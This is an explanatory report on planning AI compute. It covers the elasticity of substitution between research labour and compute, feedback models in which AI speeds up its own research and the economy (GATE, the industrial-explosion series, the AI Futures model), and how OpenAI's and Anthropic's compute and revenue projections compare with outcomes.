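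A hypothetical laboratory with 1,000 researchers illustrates how such growth could affect a headcount requirement. At first, 0.1 percent of its research compute goes to coding inference, which does the work of 10 people. After a 100-fold increase, coding inference uses 10 percent of the compute and does the work of 1,000 people, if each unit remains as useful. The laboratory's total labour, human and automated, has almost doubled, while compute for experiments has fallen by about 10 percent. Experimental compute per unit of labour has therefore fallen by more than half, even though compute per employee, the ratio the planner was tracking, has not changed.

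Moving chips from experiments to inference raises research input by 17 percent under the Cobb–Douglas assumption, with a weight of two thirds on experimental compute. The laboratory would have needed about 600 more people to get the same increase by hiring. If experiments and labour combined in fixed proportions, the move would instead reduce research input by 10 percent, because fewer chips would be left for experiments. A planner therefore has to budget separately for experiments, inference and staff, and needs an estimate of the elasticity of substitution, σ, to know how much inference is worth buying.

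The example treats an AI system as a replacement for a whole researcher. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) instead divides research into tasks that AI can perform and tasks that only people can. The tasks are complements, so each additional copy of a model adds less as long as some tasks still need people. More capable models reduce the share of tasks that need people, so the number of researchers needed depends on how capable the laboratory's models already are, which is also what the planner is trying to forecast. The paper leaves experimental compute out of its model but acknowledges that such compute could be a strong complement to research labour.

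### An experiment that could settle the value of σ

More years of company accounts would not resolve the disagreement, because staff, wages, chip prices and model sizes change together. Ho and Whitfill recommend randomly assigning compute budgets to researchers and comparing how much innovation each group produces. Cunningham and colleagues suggest randomising labour as well, using AI labour as a cheaper substitute for people. Whitfill and Wu say they plan to run randomised trials.

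Such a trial would need large differences between the groups. With a weight of two thirds on compute, doubling labour raises research input by 23 percent if σ is 0.71, by 26 percent if it is 1 and by 30 percent if it is 2.58. Research results are too irregular for a company to detect differences that small without very many teams. The proposed survey of managers has the same problem, although it could show whether they believe in strictly fixed proportions. With ten times the labour, research input would be 1.7, 2.2 or 3.2 times as large, and a company could more plausibly detect those differences in a trial. One group should receive more of both inputs, so that the researchers can distinguish a low σ from the ordinary duplication that occurs when more people work on the same problem.

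The trial also has to test whether research needs more compute as models grow, since that assumption separates Whitfill and Wu's two estimates. One way would be to apply the improvements each group found to models 10 and 100 times larger. If improvements from small budgets held up as well as those from large ones, laboratories would not need to expand their experiments in step with their training runs, and the plain-compute estimate would be closer to the truth. If they failed more often, the near-frontier estimate would be closer. Ho and Whitfill warn that testing at the largest scale takes as much compute as a frontier training run, so only a few companies could run that part of the trial.

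## Simulation models in which AI progress feeds back into its own inputs

Most of the calculations so far run in one direction, from inputs to capability, so they go wrong if capability also changes the inputs. Better models can do some of the research that produces their successors, and they earn revenue that pays for more chips.

Suppose research input and algorithmic efficiency grow at the same rate in the long run, so that λ/β in Jones's equation is 1. A laboratory that wants to become ten times as efficient then needs ten times the research input. Now suppose its models also do research, and every 1 percent gain in efficiency adds 0.5 percent to research input. By the time efficiency has risen tenfold, better models have multiplied research input by 3.2. The laboratory needs only another 3.2-fold increase from hiring people and buying chips. With growth measured in logarithms:

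growth needed in outside inputs = target growth in efficiency × (1 − feedback)

The feedback in this example is 0.5. If it were 0.9, a 1.3-fold increase in outside inputs would reach the same target. At 1 the laboratory needs no increase, and above 1 progress speeds up by itself. A planner who estimated the ratio in years when models did little research would therefore order more inputs than needed, and the error grows quickly as the feedback approaches 1.

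Forecasters simulate such feedback loops by calculating one period's output, adding part of it to the next period's inputs, and repeating. Four recent models differ in where the feedback occurs. *The AI Industrial Explosion*, a 2026 series of posts, covers physical production, while Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) covers the whole path from investment in chips to economic output. The AI Futures Project, which produced AI 2027, published a model of AI research in December 2025 and updated it in 2026. Cunningham and colleagues use a few elasticities instead of a full simulation.

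| Model | What feeds back | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| *The AI Industrial Explosion* | Output becomes new factories, machines and robots | Technology, and each industry's inputs per unit of output |
| Epoch AI's GATE | Output pays for chips, AI research and other capital | The compute needed to automate each task, and technology outside AI |
| AI Futures model | AI systems speed up AI research | How much harder or easier each doubling of the time horizon is than the last |
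| Cunningham and colleagues | More capable models add to research effort | Compute, human staff and, in the calibration, the elasticities |

### An automated economy with fixed input requirements

The industrial model is the most literal fixed-coefficient model in this debate. It assumes that every industry keeps its present methods, except that robots and AI systems replace the workers. AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* contrasts this kind of analysis with standard growth models, in which labour and capital can substitute for each other.

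To illustrate the method, suppose an economy makes one product, and each dollar of yearly output uses up 40 cents of materials, wears out 10 cents of equipment and requires 1 dollar of capital. If nobody consumes anything, the remaining 50 cents can become new capital, so the economy grows by 50 percent a year, as in the Harrod–Domar model when all income is saved.

The full model applies the same reasoning to 398 American industries. Government tables record, for example, how many dollars of steel go into each dollar of cars. Other official data give the capital each industry uses and how fast it wears out. When all industries grow at the same rate g, each good must satisfy:

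output = amount used up in production + replacement of worn-out capital + g × amount held as capital

A computer finds the highest growth rate, g, at which all 398 equations hold at once, and the size each industry must be. If labour is free and factories run their present hours, the highest g is 0.61 a year, so the economy doubles in 1.1 years.

Labour is nearly free, but robots and computers cost money. The central estimate assumes that a 30,000-dollar robot body does the physical work of about four people, and that a server costing 425,000 dollars, including its share of the data centre, does the mental work of about 130 people. The next table adds this cost and others one at a time.

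| Assumption added | Doubling time at present factory hours | Doubling time with factories staffed around the clock |
|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 1.1 years | 0.8 years |
| Cost of robots and compute | 1.2 years | 0.9 years |
| Costlier mining and energy | 1.4 years | 1.0 year |
| Delays in construction and delivery | 1.5 years | 1.2 years |
| Part of output consumed | 3.0 years | 2.2 years |

Consumption slows growth more than any of the physical constraints. Its effect depends on how much people choose to save, which cannot be inferred from production tables.

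Construction delays matter more in a fast-growing economy because capital tied up in unfinished factories produces nothing when it could be growing. At a growth rate of 0.8 a year, it could have grown fivefold in two years. The table assumes average delays of six months for buildings and one month for equipment. Tesla built its Shanghai factory in 168 days, but most factories take one to two years. *The AI Industrial Explosion* argues that the effective delay is about half the construction time, since builders commit materials gradually. If the effective delay for buildings were two years, growth with factories staffed around the clock would fall from 0.79 to about 0.48 a year, before counting costlier mining or consumption. The third part of the series sets delays industry by industry and gets a growth rate of 0.68 a year, close to the 0.63 from a similar calculation with only two kinds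 of delay.

Critics object that semiconductors could hold back the whole economy, because chipmaking is unusually complex and its most advanced equipment is hard to produce quickly. The series' author replies that chips make up a small part of the capital required, and that investors can compensate for long lead times by building more capacity. He acknowledges that a broader industry category could hide a bottleneck.

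The model cannot settle this argument because its coefficients imply that doubling spending on chip factories doubles capacity, which is what the critics doubt. The amount of compute needed to replace a worker is also very uncertain. If robots and compute cost ten times as much, growth with factories staffed around the clock falls from 0.79 to 0.46 a year. But plausible estimates of the compute needed to match a human brain span four orders of magnitude, so a tenfold test covers only part of the range.

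The coefficients for oil cannot stay constant. By the series' estimate, building the capital for an economy five times as large would take at least 2,500 billion barrels, but about 1,500 billion remain recoverable, so the economy would have to change its energy source. With solar power and four hours of battery storage at projected 2030 prices, growth would be 0.45 a year instead of 0.79.

All these rates describe an economy that already has the fastest-growing mix of industries. Machinery makes up 17.1 percent of output in that mix, compared with 1.1 percent of American output today. The second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* models the transition, using energy output as a stand-in for the size of the economy. With factories staffed around the clock, half of GDP saved and a half-year construction delay, energy output takes 4.3 years to double the first time and 2.3 years the second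 time. Applying the long-run rate from the first day would therefore predict the first doubling far too early.

Growth in this model is fast but steady because the model holds technology fixed. Epoch AI's *Explosive Growth from AI* explains why growth might accelerate. If AI automates labour and contributes even partly to innovation, then labour, capital and ideas all grow with the economy. Doubling all three more than doubles output, so each round of reinvestment brings faster growth than the last.

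### What happens to a dollar in GATE

In GATE (the Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model), an imaginary planner divides the world's output between consumption, chips, hardware research, software research and ordinary capital to maximise people's welfare over time.

*GATE* (2025) uses Nvidia's H100 chip to estimate how much compute a dollar buys. The chip costs 30,000 dollars and performs about 10^15 FLOP per second, so one dollar provides roughly 10^18 FLOP a year. Buildings, power and networking raise the price. The model's planner also pays disproportionately more when the world's stock of chips expands quickly, partly because a chip factory takes 1.6 to 2.2 years to build and start up. About 30 percent of the stock wears out or becomes obsolete each year.

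If the dollar goes to research instead, it raises hardware or software efficiency according to equations of the same form as Jones's. Unlike better hardware, which affects only new chips, better software improves every chip already installed.

The planner then divides the effective compute between training and inference. Training raises the share of tasks that AI can do, which rises steadily with the logarithm of compute between a starting threshold and the amount needed for full automation. The distance between these two amounts is called the FLOP gap. Suppose the gap is five orders of magnitude and the largest training run has reached 10^27 FLOP, which is above the threshold. At the simple price, a billion dollars' worth of chips used for a year would double that run and automate another 6 percent of the tasks that people did at the start. If the largest run had already reached 10^30 FLOP,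 the same billion dollars would automate less than another 0.01 percent.

In GATE, "digital workers" do the automated tasks, and their number equals the inference compute divided by the compute each one needs. GATE treats tasks as complements, with an elasticity of substitution (σ) below 1, so the tasks left to people limit output. The table shows the economy's combined labour input, starting from 1, if σ is 0.5 and every automated task has unlimited digital workers.

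| Share of tasks automated | Displaced workers move to the remaining tasks | Displaced workers stop working |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 | 2 |
| 90% | 100 | 10 |
| 99% | 10,000 | 100 |

Most of the gain comes near the end, when few tasks still need people. Output rises less than labour input because production also needs capital and land. If the elasticity of output with respect to labour is 0.6, a hundredfold increase in labour input raises output about 16-fold while capital and land stay fixed. The planner reinvests part of the extra output in chips and research, and the cycle repeats.

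Users can set the compute needed for full automation, the FLOP gap, the returns to research, σ and the cost of rapid expansion. The first two largely determine the timing. If full automation takes 10^36 FLOP, automation begins to spread at 10^31 FLOP with a gap of five orders of magnitude and at 10^28 FLOP with a gap of eight. The returns to research determine how soon the economy can afford these amounts of effective compute, and σ determines how much output rises before the last tasks are automated.

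In early runs of the model, Epoch AI found that investment in compute might exceed 10 percent of world GDP, about 50 times the level at the time, and that growth during automation could be 2 to 20 times the recent average of about 3 percent. But the default settings put 20 percent of world output into AI immediately, which Epoch AI calls unrealistic. In the model, the planner also knows in advance that automation will succeed, and digital workers can replace people without robots or other equipment. Users can add uncertainty about automation, which makes the planner invest more cautiously. Epoch AI recommends treating the results as a description of how the model's parts interact rather than as precise predictions.

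### How the difficulty of each doubling moves a forecast

In the AI Futures model, the user can set whether each doubling of the time horizon is harder or easier than the one before. Under the Whitfill formula, every doubling requires the same 4.6-fold increase in effective compute. Starting from a doubling that required that increase, the next would require a 4.0-fold increase if each doubling were 10 percent easier than the last, measured in logarithms, or a 5.4-fold increase if each were 10 percent harder.

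The simplified calculation below shows how such an assumption affects dates. It starts from a 16-hour horizon, with the first doubling taking four months and effective compute growing at a constant rate.

| Time for each doubling, compared with the last | 3 doublings (about three working weeks) | 7 doublings (about one working year) | 10 doublings (about eight working years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% less | 11 months | 21 months | 26 months |
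| The same | 12 months | 28 months | 40 months |
| 10% more | 13 months | 38 months | 64 months |

If each doubling takes 10 percent less time than the one before, the total time can never exceed 40 months. The horizon becomes infinite at 40 months, even though AI has not sped up research. Feedback widens the range of dates, because on an easier path AI systems also start contributing to research sooner.

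A simulation can show that the assumed ratio of each doubling time to the last matters more than other assumptions. Making every doubling take 10 percent longer delays the tenth by 4 months, while making each doubling take 10 percent longer than the one before delays it by 24 months. Which ratio is correct has to be settled by evidence from outside the simulation. After three doublings, the fastest and slowest of the three paths are each only about a month from the middle one. That gap is well within the error on METR's measurements, which is about a full doubling in each direction. Forecasters who agree about all the data so far can therefore disagree by years about when a distant target will be reached.

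### When growth becomes explosive

The estimates of σ between research labour and compute in the previous section range from about 0 to 2.58. In a feedback model, σ determines whether AI labour can keep speeding up research when compute is fixed. Suppose better algorithms let a laboratory run more AI researchers on the same chips, so that research labour grows in proportion to algorithmic efficiency (A). Jones's equation then gives the conditions for explosive growth, in which A would become infinite in finite time.

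| σ between labour and compute | Research input as labour grows | Condition for explosive growth |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | Approaches a ceiling | Impossible with fixed compute |
| Exactly 1 | Grows as A to the power of labour's weight | Labour's weight × λ/β above 1 |
| Above 1 | Eventually grows in proportion to A | λ/β above 1 |

If σ is exactly 1 and labour has a weight of one third, λ/β must exceed 3. Ho and Whitfill's estimate of λ/β, 0.96, is well below that threshold but only slightly below the one that applies when σ is above 1.

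A static production function such as the CES formula gives the research input from a particular mix of labour and compute at one moment, but whether progress accelerates depends on how the mix changes and how fast new ideas become harder to find. With a σ of 2.58, a λ/β of 1.5 and a weight of one third on labour, progress slows at first because one third of 1.5 is 0.5, which is below the threshold of 1 needed for acceleration. As AI labour accumulates, research depends less on compute, and progress starts to accelerate once labour has grown about tenfold relative to compute. An economist who saw only the early slowdown might wrongly rule out an explosion.

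A low σ does not rule out accelerating growth, because it imposes a ceiling only while compute is fixed. The ceiling rises as compute grows, so it rises with capability if better models earn money that buys more chips. In GATE, σ between tasks is always below 1, but growth still accelerates because AI can eventually do every task.

### A threshold for self-sustaining acceleration

Cunningham and colleagues avoid choosing a production function by asking how strong the whole loop is at present. They call an acceleration self-sustaining if AI progress keeps speeding up without any growth in outside inputs such as staff and training compute. It requires:

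return to research × response of research to capability × response of capability to efficiency > 1

The return to research is the long-run ratio λ/β. Cunningham and colleagues assume that algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both grown about threefold a year, so the return is about 1. To model how capability responds, they use their slope of 6.5 ECI points per unit of log compute and assume that better algorithms help as much as more compute.

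A 1 percent gain in efficiency raises the ECI by 0.065 points. If each point makes research 15 percent more productive, research effort rises by about 1 percent, which eventually raises efficiency by another 1 percent. So 15 percent per point is the threshold at which the feedback loop just sustains itself. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have reached this threshold if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 had raised its research productivity by 15 percent.

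Nobody has measured that response directly. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. At that time, studies had not established that AI sped up engineers. Anthropic staff reported a fourfold gain from Claude Mythos Preview, which is about 9 percent per point, compounded, when spread over those 16 points. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that progress is not yet self-sustaining.

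Feedback changes a planner's requirements even when it is below the threshold. At 9 percent per point, the feedback is about 0.56, so growth in outside research inputs would eventually produce about 2.3 times as much efficiency growth as it would without feedback.

The 9 percent average is probably too high, because the fourfold gain covers only the work that people do. The corresponding rise in total research input, calculated in the previous section, is 1.6-fold, or about 3 percent per point. But the gain per point could also have increased recently without the average showing it. If the whole fourfold gain had come during the last 8 points, each of those would have been worth about 19 percent, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the response has been rising.

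The threshold is also uncertain, because it changes if the return to research is based on Epoch AI's best guess of tenfold algorithmic progress a year, or if the response of capability is based on the average slope within the Llama families.

| Algorithmic progress per year | ECI points per unit of log compute | Research gain needed per ECI point |
|---|---|---|
| 3× | 6.5 | 15% |
| 3× | 3.9 | 26% |
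| 10× | 6.5 | 7% |
| 10× | 3.9 | 12% |

The reported 9 percent would already meet the condition in the third row. Research effort may also have grown more than threefold a year since laboratories began using more inference for coding. If so, the return to research would be lower and the threshold higher.

The condition describes the loop at one moment, and Cunningham and colleagues give several reasons why the loop could later weaken. AI may improve only some of the algorithms that a model depends on. For example, if the code that runs on the chips is 50 percent efficient, its speed can at most double, and further progress then depends on other improvements. AI may also improve more at optimising algorithms than at work that is harder to test. And if the best algorithms only work at large scale, as Gundlach and colleagues' experiments suggest, capability will stop rising when training compute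 stops growing.

Revenue could strengthen the loop. Cunningham and colleagues leave it out of their calibration, partly because they expect it to act more slowly, but their equations can include it. If each ECI point raised a company's budget by 10 percent and its training compute grew in proportion, the revenue loop would have a strength of 0.10 × 6.5 = 0.65. Adding the research loop's 0.56 gives 1.21, so the two together would sustain an acceleration that neither could sustain alone. The 10 percent is only an example, because laboratories still pay for much of their compute with investors' money, and nobody has published a reliable estimate of how much funding a given improvement attracts.

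Cunningham and colleagues would like to see a randomised trial of how much extra capability raises productivity. A laboratory could randomly assign older and newer models to its research teams and compare their progress. If the models were one point apart, the trial would need a great many teams to distinguish a 9 percent gain from a 15 percent one. Fewer teams would be needed if the models were 8 points apart, because the same rates per point would compound to a twofold or threefold gain.

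## Investment plans and past forecasts compared with what happened

Developers have to order chips, buildings and electricity based on estimates of the compute they will need, often years before they know whether those estimates were right. Outsiders now have enough evidence to check which numbers in recent company plans and older forecasts were wrong.

### From operations to chips, money and power

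Chips rarely run at full speed during training, because they wait for data from one another and stop when hardware fails. Utilisation is the share of its peak speed that a chip achieves on average. It enters directly into the number of chips a training run needs:

chips = training compute ÷ (peak FLOP per second per chip × utilisation × length of the run in seconds)

The table applies this to a run of 10^27 FLOP on Nvidia H100s, using the price and speed that Epoch AI used in GATE and an assumed power draw of 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including its share of cooling and networking.

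| Length of run | Utilisation | Chips | Price of the chips | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 days | 30% | 386,000 | $11.6 billion | 540 MW |
| 100 days | 40% | 289,000 | $8.7 billion | 405 MW |
| 200 days | 30% | 193,000 | $5.8 billion | 270 MW |

If the chips last three years, 100 days of use at 30 percent utilisation accounts for about $1.1 billion of their price. But someone still has to pay the full $11.6 billion in advance and construct a building to house them.

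Cost estimates that ignore utilisation come out too low. In *AI and Compute*, a projection for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Lohn and Musser (2022) estimated that GPT-3 cost $1.65 million to train, assuming low prices and chips that always ran at full speed. They thought $4.6 million was probably more accurate.

Power needs can grow faster than spending. Training compute has grown about fivefold a year and chip performance per dollar 1.49-fold. Heffernan's *The 2030 Compute Landscape* cites a study in which the energy efficiency of AI supercomputers improved only 1.34-fold a year. If these rates continue for three years and training runs stay the same length, compute grows 125-fold, spending on chips 38-fold and power 52-fold. A developer that now trains on a 300-megawatt cluster would then need one drawing nearly 16 gigawatts.

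Developers have avoided part of this increase by training for longer. Heffernan reports an Epoch AI estimate that training runs have lengthened by a factor of 1.5 each year. At that rate, a 100-day run would last 338 days after three years, and the developer would need less than 5 gigawatts. Few developers could train for much longer than that, because their chips and methods would be out of date by the end.

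### Why an affordable requirement can be late

The lead time is the delay between planning a new model and deploying it. Epoch AI estimates how it grows with the amount a laboratory invests in compute.

| Investment in compute | Main constraint | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Under $30 million | Renting chips | Almost none |
| $30 million to $1 billion | Buying chips | About 6 months |
| $3 billion | Building a data centre | 1 to 2 years |
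| $10 billion to $30 billion | Building a very large data centre or a power plant | 2 to 3 years |
| $30 billion | Upgrading a chip factory | 2 years |
| $300 billion | Building a new chip factory | 4 to 5 years |

Suppose a developer wants a time horizon eight times as long within two years, and the coefficient in the Whitfill formula is 1. If the developer starts with $4 billion worth of compute, it needs about $14 billion worth after allowing for cheaper chips. Even if investors supplied the money on the first day, the developer would miss its deadline, because a data centre of that size takes two to three years to build.

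A long lead time also magnifies errors in a planner's ratio. If algorithmic progress could be either threefold or tenfold a year, the compute requirement is uncertain by a factor of 1.8 six months from now and by a factor of 37 three years from now. A company that rents chips can wait to see which rate is right, but one that needs a power plant has to order the plant before it finds out.

Epoch AI's best guess is that each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to a project's lead time. OpenAI probably had more than $15 billion worth of compute in 2025, and its stock was growing 2.2-fold a year. At that rate it would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but Epoch AI expects longer lead times to delay this to around 2035. Going from $15 billion to $1 trillion would add only about two years to the lead time of a single project. The forecast delay is longer because Epoch AI expects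 investors to expand in stages and wait for the returns from each stage before paying for the next, so the delays add up.

Epoch AI adds that training compute could keep growing fivefold a year for another one or two years if laboratories gave final training runs a larger share of their chips. If OpenAI's compute for final runs grew fivefold a year and its total R&D compute grew 2.2-fold, the share used for final runs would rise from 9.6 percent in 2024 to 22 percent after one year and 50 percent after two, and would exceed 100 percent in the third.

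Individual projects differ widely from these averages. xAI built its Colossus data centre in 122 days, while Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion to take four to five years. Epoch AI also thinks lead times might rise by only about four months per tenfold increase, and that a government willing to spend heavily could shorten them.

OpenAI has so far grown faster than the forecast assumed. Its capacity roughly tripled in 2025, and its compute commitments for 2026 were about triple its 2025 budget. However, the longest lead times apply to a scale it has not reached, and new causes of delay have appeared. The Business Times' *OpenAI announces changes to how it handles data centres amid outcry* reports that local opposition disrupted at least 45 American projects worth $68 billion in the second quarter of 2026, according to the research group Data Center Watch. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global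 affairs officer, said in November that some of OpenAI's own projects might be late.

### OpenAI's revenue per gigawatt

To decide how much computing capacity to order, some companies compare it with revenue. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, published such a comparison in *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* (January 2026). She measures compute by the power it draws, and annualises revenue by multiplying a recent month's figure by twelve.

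| Year | Compute | Annualised revenue | Revenue per gigawatt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.2 GW | $2 billion | $10 billion |
| 2024 | 0.6 GW | $6 billion | $10 billion |
| 2025 | About 1.9 GW | Over $20 billion | About $10.5 billion |

Friar concludes that revenue "directly tracks available compute" and that more compute would have brought in customers and revenue faster. If she is right, a planner who wants $100 billion in revenue can order about 10 gigawatts of compute.

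The ratio is less steady when measured in units other than gigawatts and annualised revenue. Chips have become more efficient, so a gigawatt supported more operations in 2025 than in 2023. If OpenAI's chips improved 1.34-fold a year, the rate Heffernan cites, its computing speed grew about 17-fold over the two years while its power grew 9.5-fold, and revenue per operation fell by about 40 percent.

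The revenue figures also depend on the source. The Energy Mag's *OpenAI’s Spending Reportedly Hit $34 Billion in 2025 as AI Race Intensified* (2026), citing the Financial Times, puts OpenAI's revenue for all of 2025 at about $13 billion, or $6.8 billion per gigawatt. It also reports that revenue was running at $1 billion per quarter at the end of 2024 and $2 billion per month a year later. At those rates, annualised revenue per gigawatt rose from about $6.7 billion to $12.6 billion.

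Even a perfectly steady ratio would have several possible explanations. Customers may have been waiting for capacity, so new chips brought in revenue as soon as they were running. Or OpenAI may have ordered compute in proportion to the revenue it expected. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Compute Spend Could Hit $600 Billion by 2030* relays a CNBC report in which people familiar with the company said it designed its spending plan to follow expected revenue more closely. Better models could also have both raised demand and attracted the investment that paid for chips.

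These explanations lead to different advice. If supply is the limit, another gigawatt earns roughly the usual amount, but if the budget follows demand, it could stand idle. Friar acknowledges that capacity and usage each sometimes run ahead of the other, so both explanations may be true at different times. Three yearly figures are too few to tell them apart. Construction delays could help, because a vote against a data centre reduces supply without changing demand. If revenue then fell below its trend and recovered when the capacity arrived, that would be good evidence for a supply limit.

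Revenue per gigawatt also depends on prices and on how much of its compute OpenAI uses for research. OpenAI's *Building abundant intelligence* (July 2026) announced that the company had cut the price of its GPT-5.6 Luna model by 80 percent and reduced its serving costs by 20 percent. If the compute needed to answer a request also fell by 20 percent, a chip running Luna at full capacity would earn a quarter as much as before. OpenAI could still gain if lower prices created demand for chips that had been idle.

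### Anthropic's changing ratio and the cost of guessing wrong

Anthropic's revenue per dollar of compute has changed far more than OpenAI's revenue per gigawatt. Tom's Hardware calculates that Anthropic's ratio rose from $0.40 in the first quarter of 2025 to $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026. A planner using the earlier ratio would have estimated that Anthropic needed $29 billion of compute to earn its $11.6 billion of revenue in the later quarter, but it spent about $5.6 billion.

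Over the year to that quarter, according to Hindustan Times, revenue grew 14.7-fold (up 1,368 percent) and compute costs grew fourfold (up 300 percent). The ratio of revenue to compute costs is no steadier when only the compute used to serve customers is counted. Revenue per dollar of that compute rose from $1.14 in the first half of 2025 to $6.84 in the first half of 2026.

Anthropic also had to order capacity without knowing how fast demand would grow. In May 2026 the French technology site Clubic reported Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that the company had planned for tenfold growth a year, but that revenue and usage had grown about eightyfold at an annual rate in the first quarter. At those rates, demand after three months would be 3.0 times its starting level instead of the planned 1.8 times, which is two thirds higher than planned.

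Growth then slowed. Quarterly revenue grew about 2.5-fold between the first and second quarters, equivalent to 37-fold a year. In the third quarter it grew only 45 percent, to $16.8 billion, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. That is equivalent to 4.4-fold a year, less than half the growth Anthropic had planned for. A slowdown like this could make capacity that seemed much too small in the spring seem too large within a few quarters.

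A company that buys too little compute has to turn customers away, but if it buys too much, it pays for idle chips. If a dollar of serving compute brings in $6.84 when customers use it and nothing otherwise, the purchase breaks even when the chance of use is about 15 percent. If revenue also has to cover the research compute behind each sale, the return falls to $2.08 and the required chance rises to 48 percent. At the early 2025 ratio of $0.40, the purchase would lose money even if customers were certain to use the capacity. This calculation leaves out staff, marketing and partner fees, which would raise the required chance.

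Large sums are at risk because the contracts last for years. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026) cites a Reuters report that Anthropic expected to spend at least $518 billion over a decade, about 80 percent of it on commitments that it could not cancel or had to pay regardless of use. MarketWatch's higher estimate of up to $807 billion includes spending that depends on conditions such as how much capacity suppliers deliver. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) explains this for a similar tally by the New York Times.

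Tom's Hardware estimates that the five largest deals would cost an average of $103 billion a year once suppliers deliver the capacity. The company's annualised revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was about $67 billion. If revenue stayed at that level, the five deals would exceed it by about $36 billion a year. Kahn (2026) emphasises in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that customers can leave at any time.

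### How OpenAI's spending projections changed

OpenAI's plans changed repeatedly within a year. In November 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that the company had committed to $1.4 trillion of computing over eight years. In February 2026, OpenAI told investors that it aimed to spend about $600 billion on compute by 2030. In July, Hess (2026) reported a figure of $750 billion in *OpenAI compute spending to reportedly rise from US$600B to US$750B*. Stan (2026) reported in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* that a company presentation from the same month gave a total of about $856 billion.

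Part of the increase may come from a change in definition. Stan notes that the February figure covered compute, while the presentation's figure covered computing power and infrastructure.

OpenAI's 2030 revenue target also rose, from over $280 billion to $350 billion. Dividing cumulative compute spending by 2030 revenue gives a ratio of about 2.1 in February and 2.4 in July. If the definitions match, the higher revenue target explains a 25 percent increase in spending, and a further 14 percent increase came from OpenAI expecting to spend more on compute for each dollar of revenue. So the company was not applying a fixed ratio, even though Friar had reported a nearly constant one in January.

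A later estimate of OpenAI's spending on computing infrastructure is lower, at $614 billion by 2030. Mark Moerdler of the research firm Bernstein added up OpenAI's disclosed contracts and assumed that every contract runs to schedule, according to IT之家's *伯恩斯坦：OpenAI 至 2030 年算力基础设施支出或达 6140 亿美元，低于此前 7500 亿美元传闻*, a Chinese news report from November 2026. Delays and cancellations would reduce the total. The estimate also leaves out contracts that OpenAI has not disclosed or signed, so it does not refute the higher projections.

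OpenAI's forecasts of its own cash use have been further off, and over a much shorter period. The table combines figures from The Information, a technology news site, as reported by The Decoder (2026) and CNA's *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026).

| Date of forecast | Cash used in 2026 | Cash used in 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| First quarter of 2025 | $8 billion | $20 billion |
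| Third quarter of 2025 | $17 billion | $35 billion |
| First quarter of 2026 | $25 billion | $57 billion |
| December 2026 | $45 billion | $40 billion |

The estimate for 2026 rose more than fivefold in under two years. It is unclear from the figures whether OpenAI's original plan came to cost more or the company expanded the plan. Cash use is also a poor proxy for compute. Between May and July 2026, OpenAI lowered its forecast of total cash use through 2030 from about $305 billion to $278 billion while raising its compute projections. Partners pay for much of the construction, so the company can order more capacity without spending more of its own cash in the same years.

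### Requirements from companies that are raising money

Companies that publish compute requirements are often asking investors to fund that compute. OpenAI prepared its July presentation for a computing deal. Friar published her comparison of compute with revenue in January 2026, shortly before a funding round that reached $122 billion in March. Tom's Hardware notes that a cynical reader could take her post as an attempt to calm investors.

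Outsiders make such calculations too. In a modern counterpart of the financing gap, the bank HSBC estimated in 2025 that OpenAI would need at least another $207 billion of compute to keep up with its growth plans (Fortune, 2025).

OpenAI answers that "demand for AI exceeds available compute supply today", as a spokesman told the Wall Street Journal in 2025. Friar adds that the company commits capital in stages as demand appears, and keeps its contracts flexible. In the July statement she writes that the company uses technical and commercial milestones to help decide when projects go ahead.

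Staged spending limits the cost of a wrong ratio if the company can still cancel the later stages. Outsiders would have to see OpenAI's contracts to know whether they allow this, and Fortune reports that OpenAI planned to spend almost $100 billion on backup capacity alone. Investors have become more cautious. OpenAI first sought at least $30 billion in its latest round, then cut its target to $15 billion to $20 billion amid doubts about spending on AI infrastructure, according to Nairametrics' *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026).

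A company's interest in a high number is a reason to compare the stated ratio with audited revenue and with the capacity already running. The number may still be right, and forecasters with nothing to sell have also made large errors.

### OpenAI's 2018 trend and CSET's limits

In 2018, OpenAI researchers reported that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, or grown about 11.5-fold a year. In 2022, Lohn and Musser extended this trend to see when it would become impossible to sustain.

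They priced compute at about $450 per petaFLOPS-day (8.6 × 10^19 FLOP). At that price, training the largest model on the trend would cost more than the GDP of the United States by June 2026. If compute per dollar doubled every four years, the date would move only to November 2026, and if it doubled every two years, only to May 2027.

They also compared the trend with the supply of chips, which they estimated at roughly 35 million a year for all data centres. If the trend continued, a single model would need all of those chips for three years by December 2025. They knew their count was rough, but with growth of 11.5-fold a year, even a tenfold error would move the date by only about a year. Large errors in the ratios can have little effect on this kind of forecast because it assumes such fast growth.

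Lohn and Musser concluded that the trend would break within two to three years and might already have broken, since GPT-3 had used less than a fifth of the compute the trend implied for its release date. They were right. At the actual growth rate of about fivefold a year, compute rises from GPT-3's level to about 2 × 10^27 FLOP by the end of 2025, while the old trend reaches around 1.6 × 10^30.

The old trend failed because it required developers to keep increasing training compute faster than either budgets or chip factories could support. Lohn and Musser were less accurate about what would follow. They expected researchers to shift from adding compute to developing better algorithms and specialised applications. Algorithms did improve, but developers also kept increasing training compute several-fold every year.

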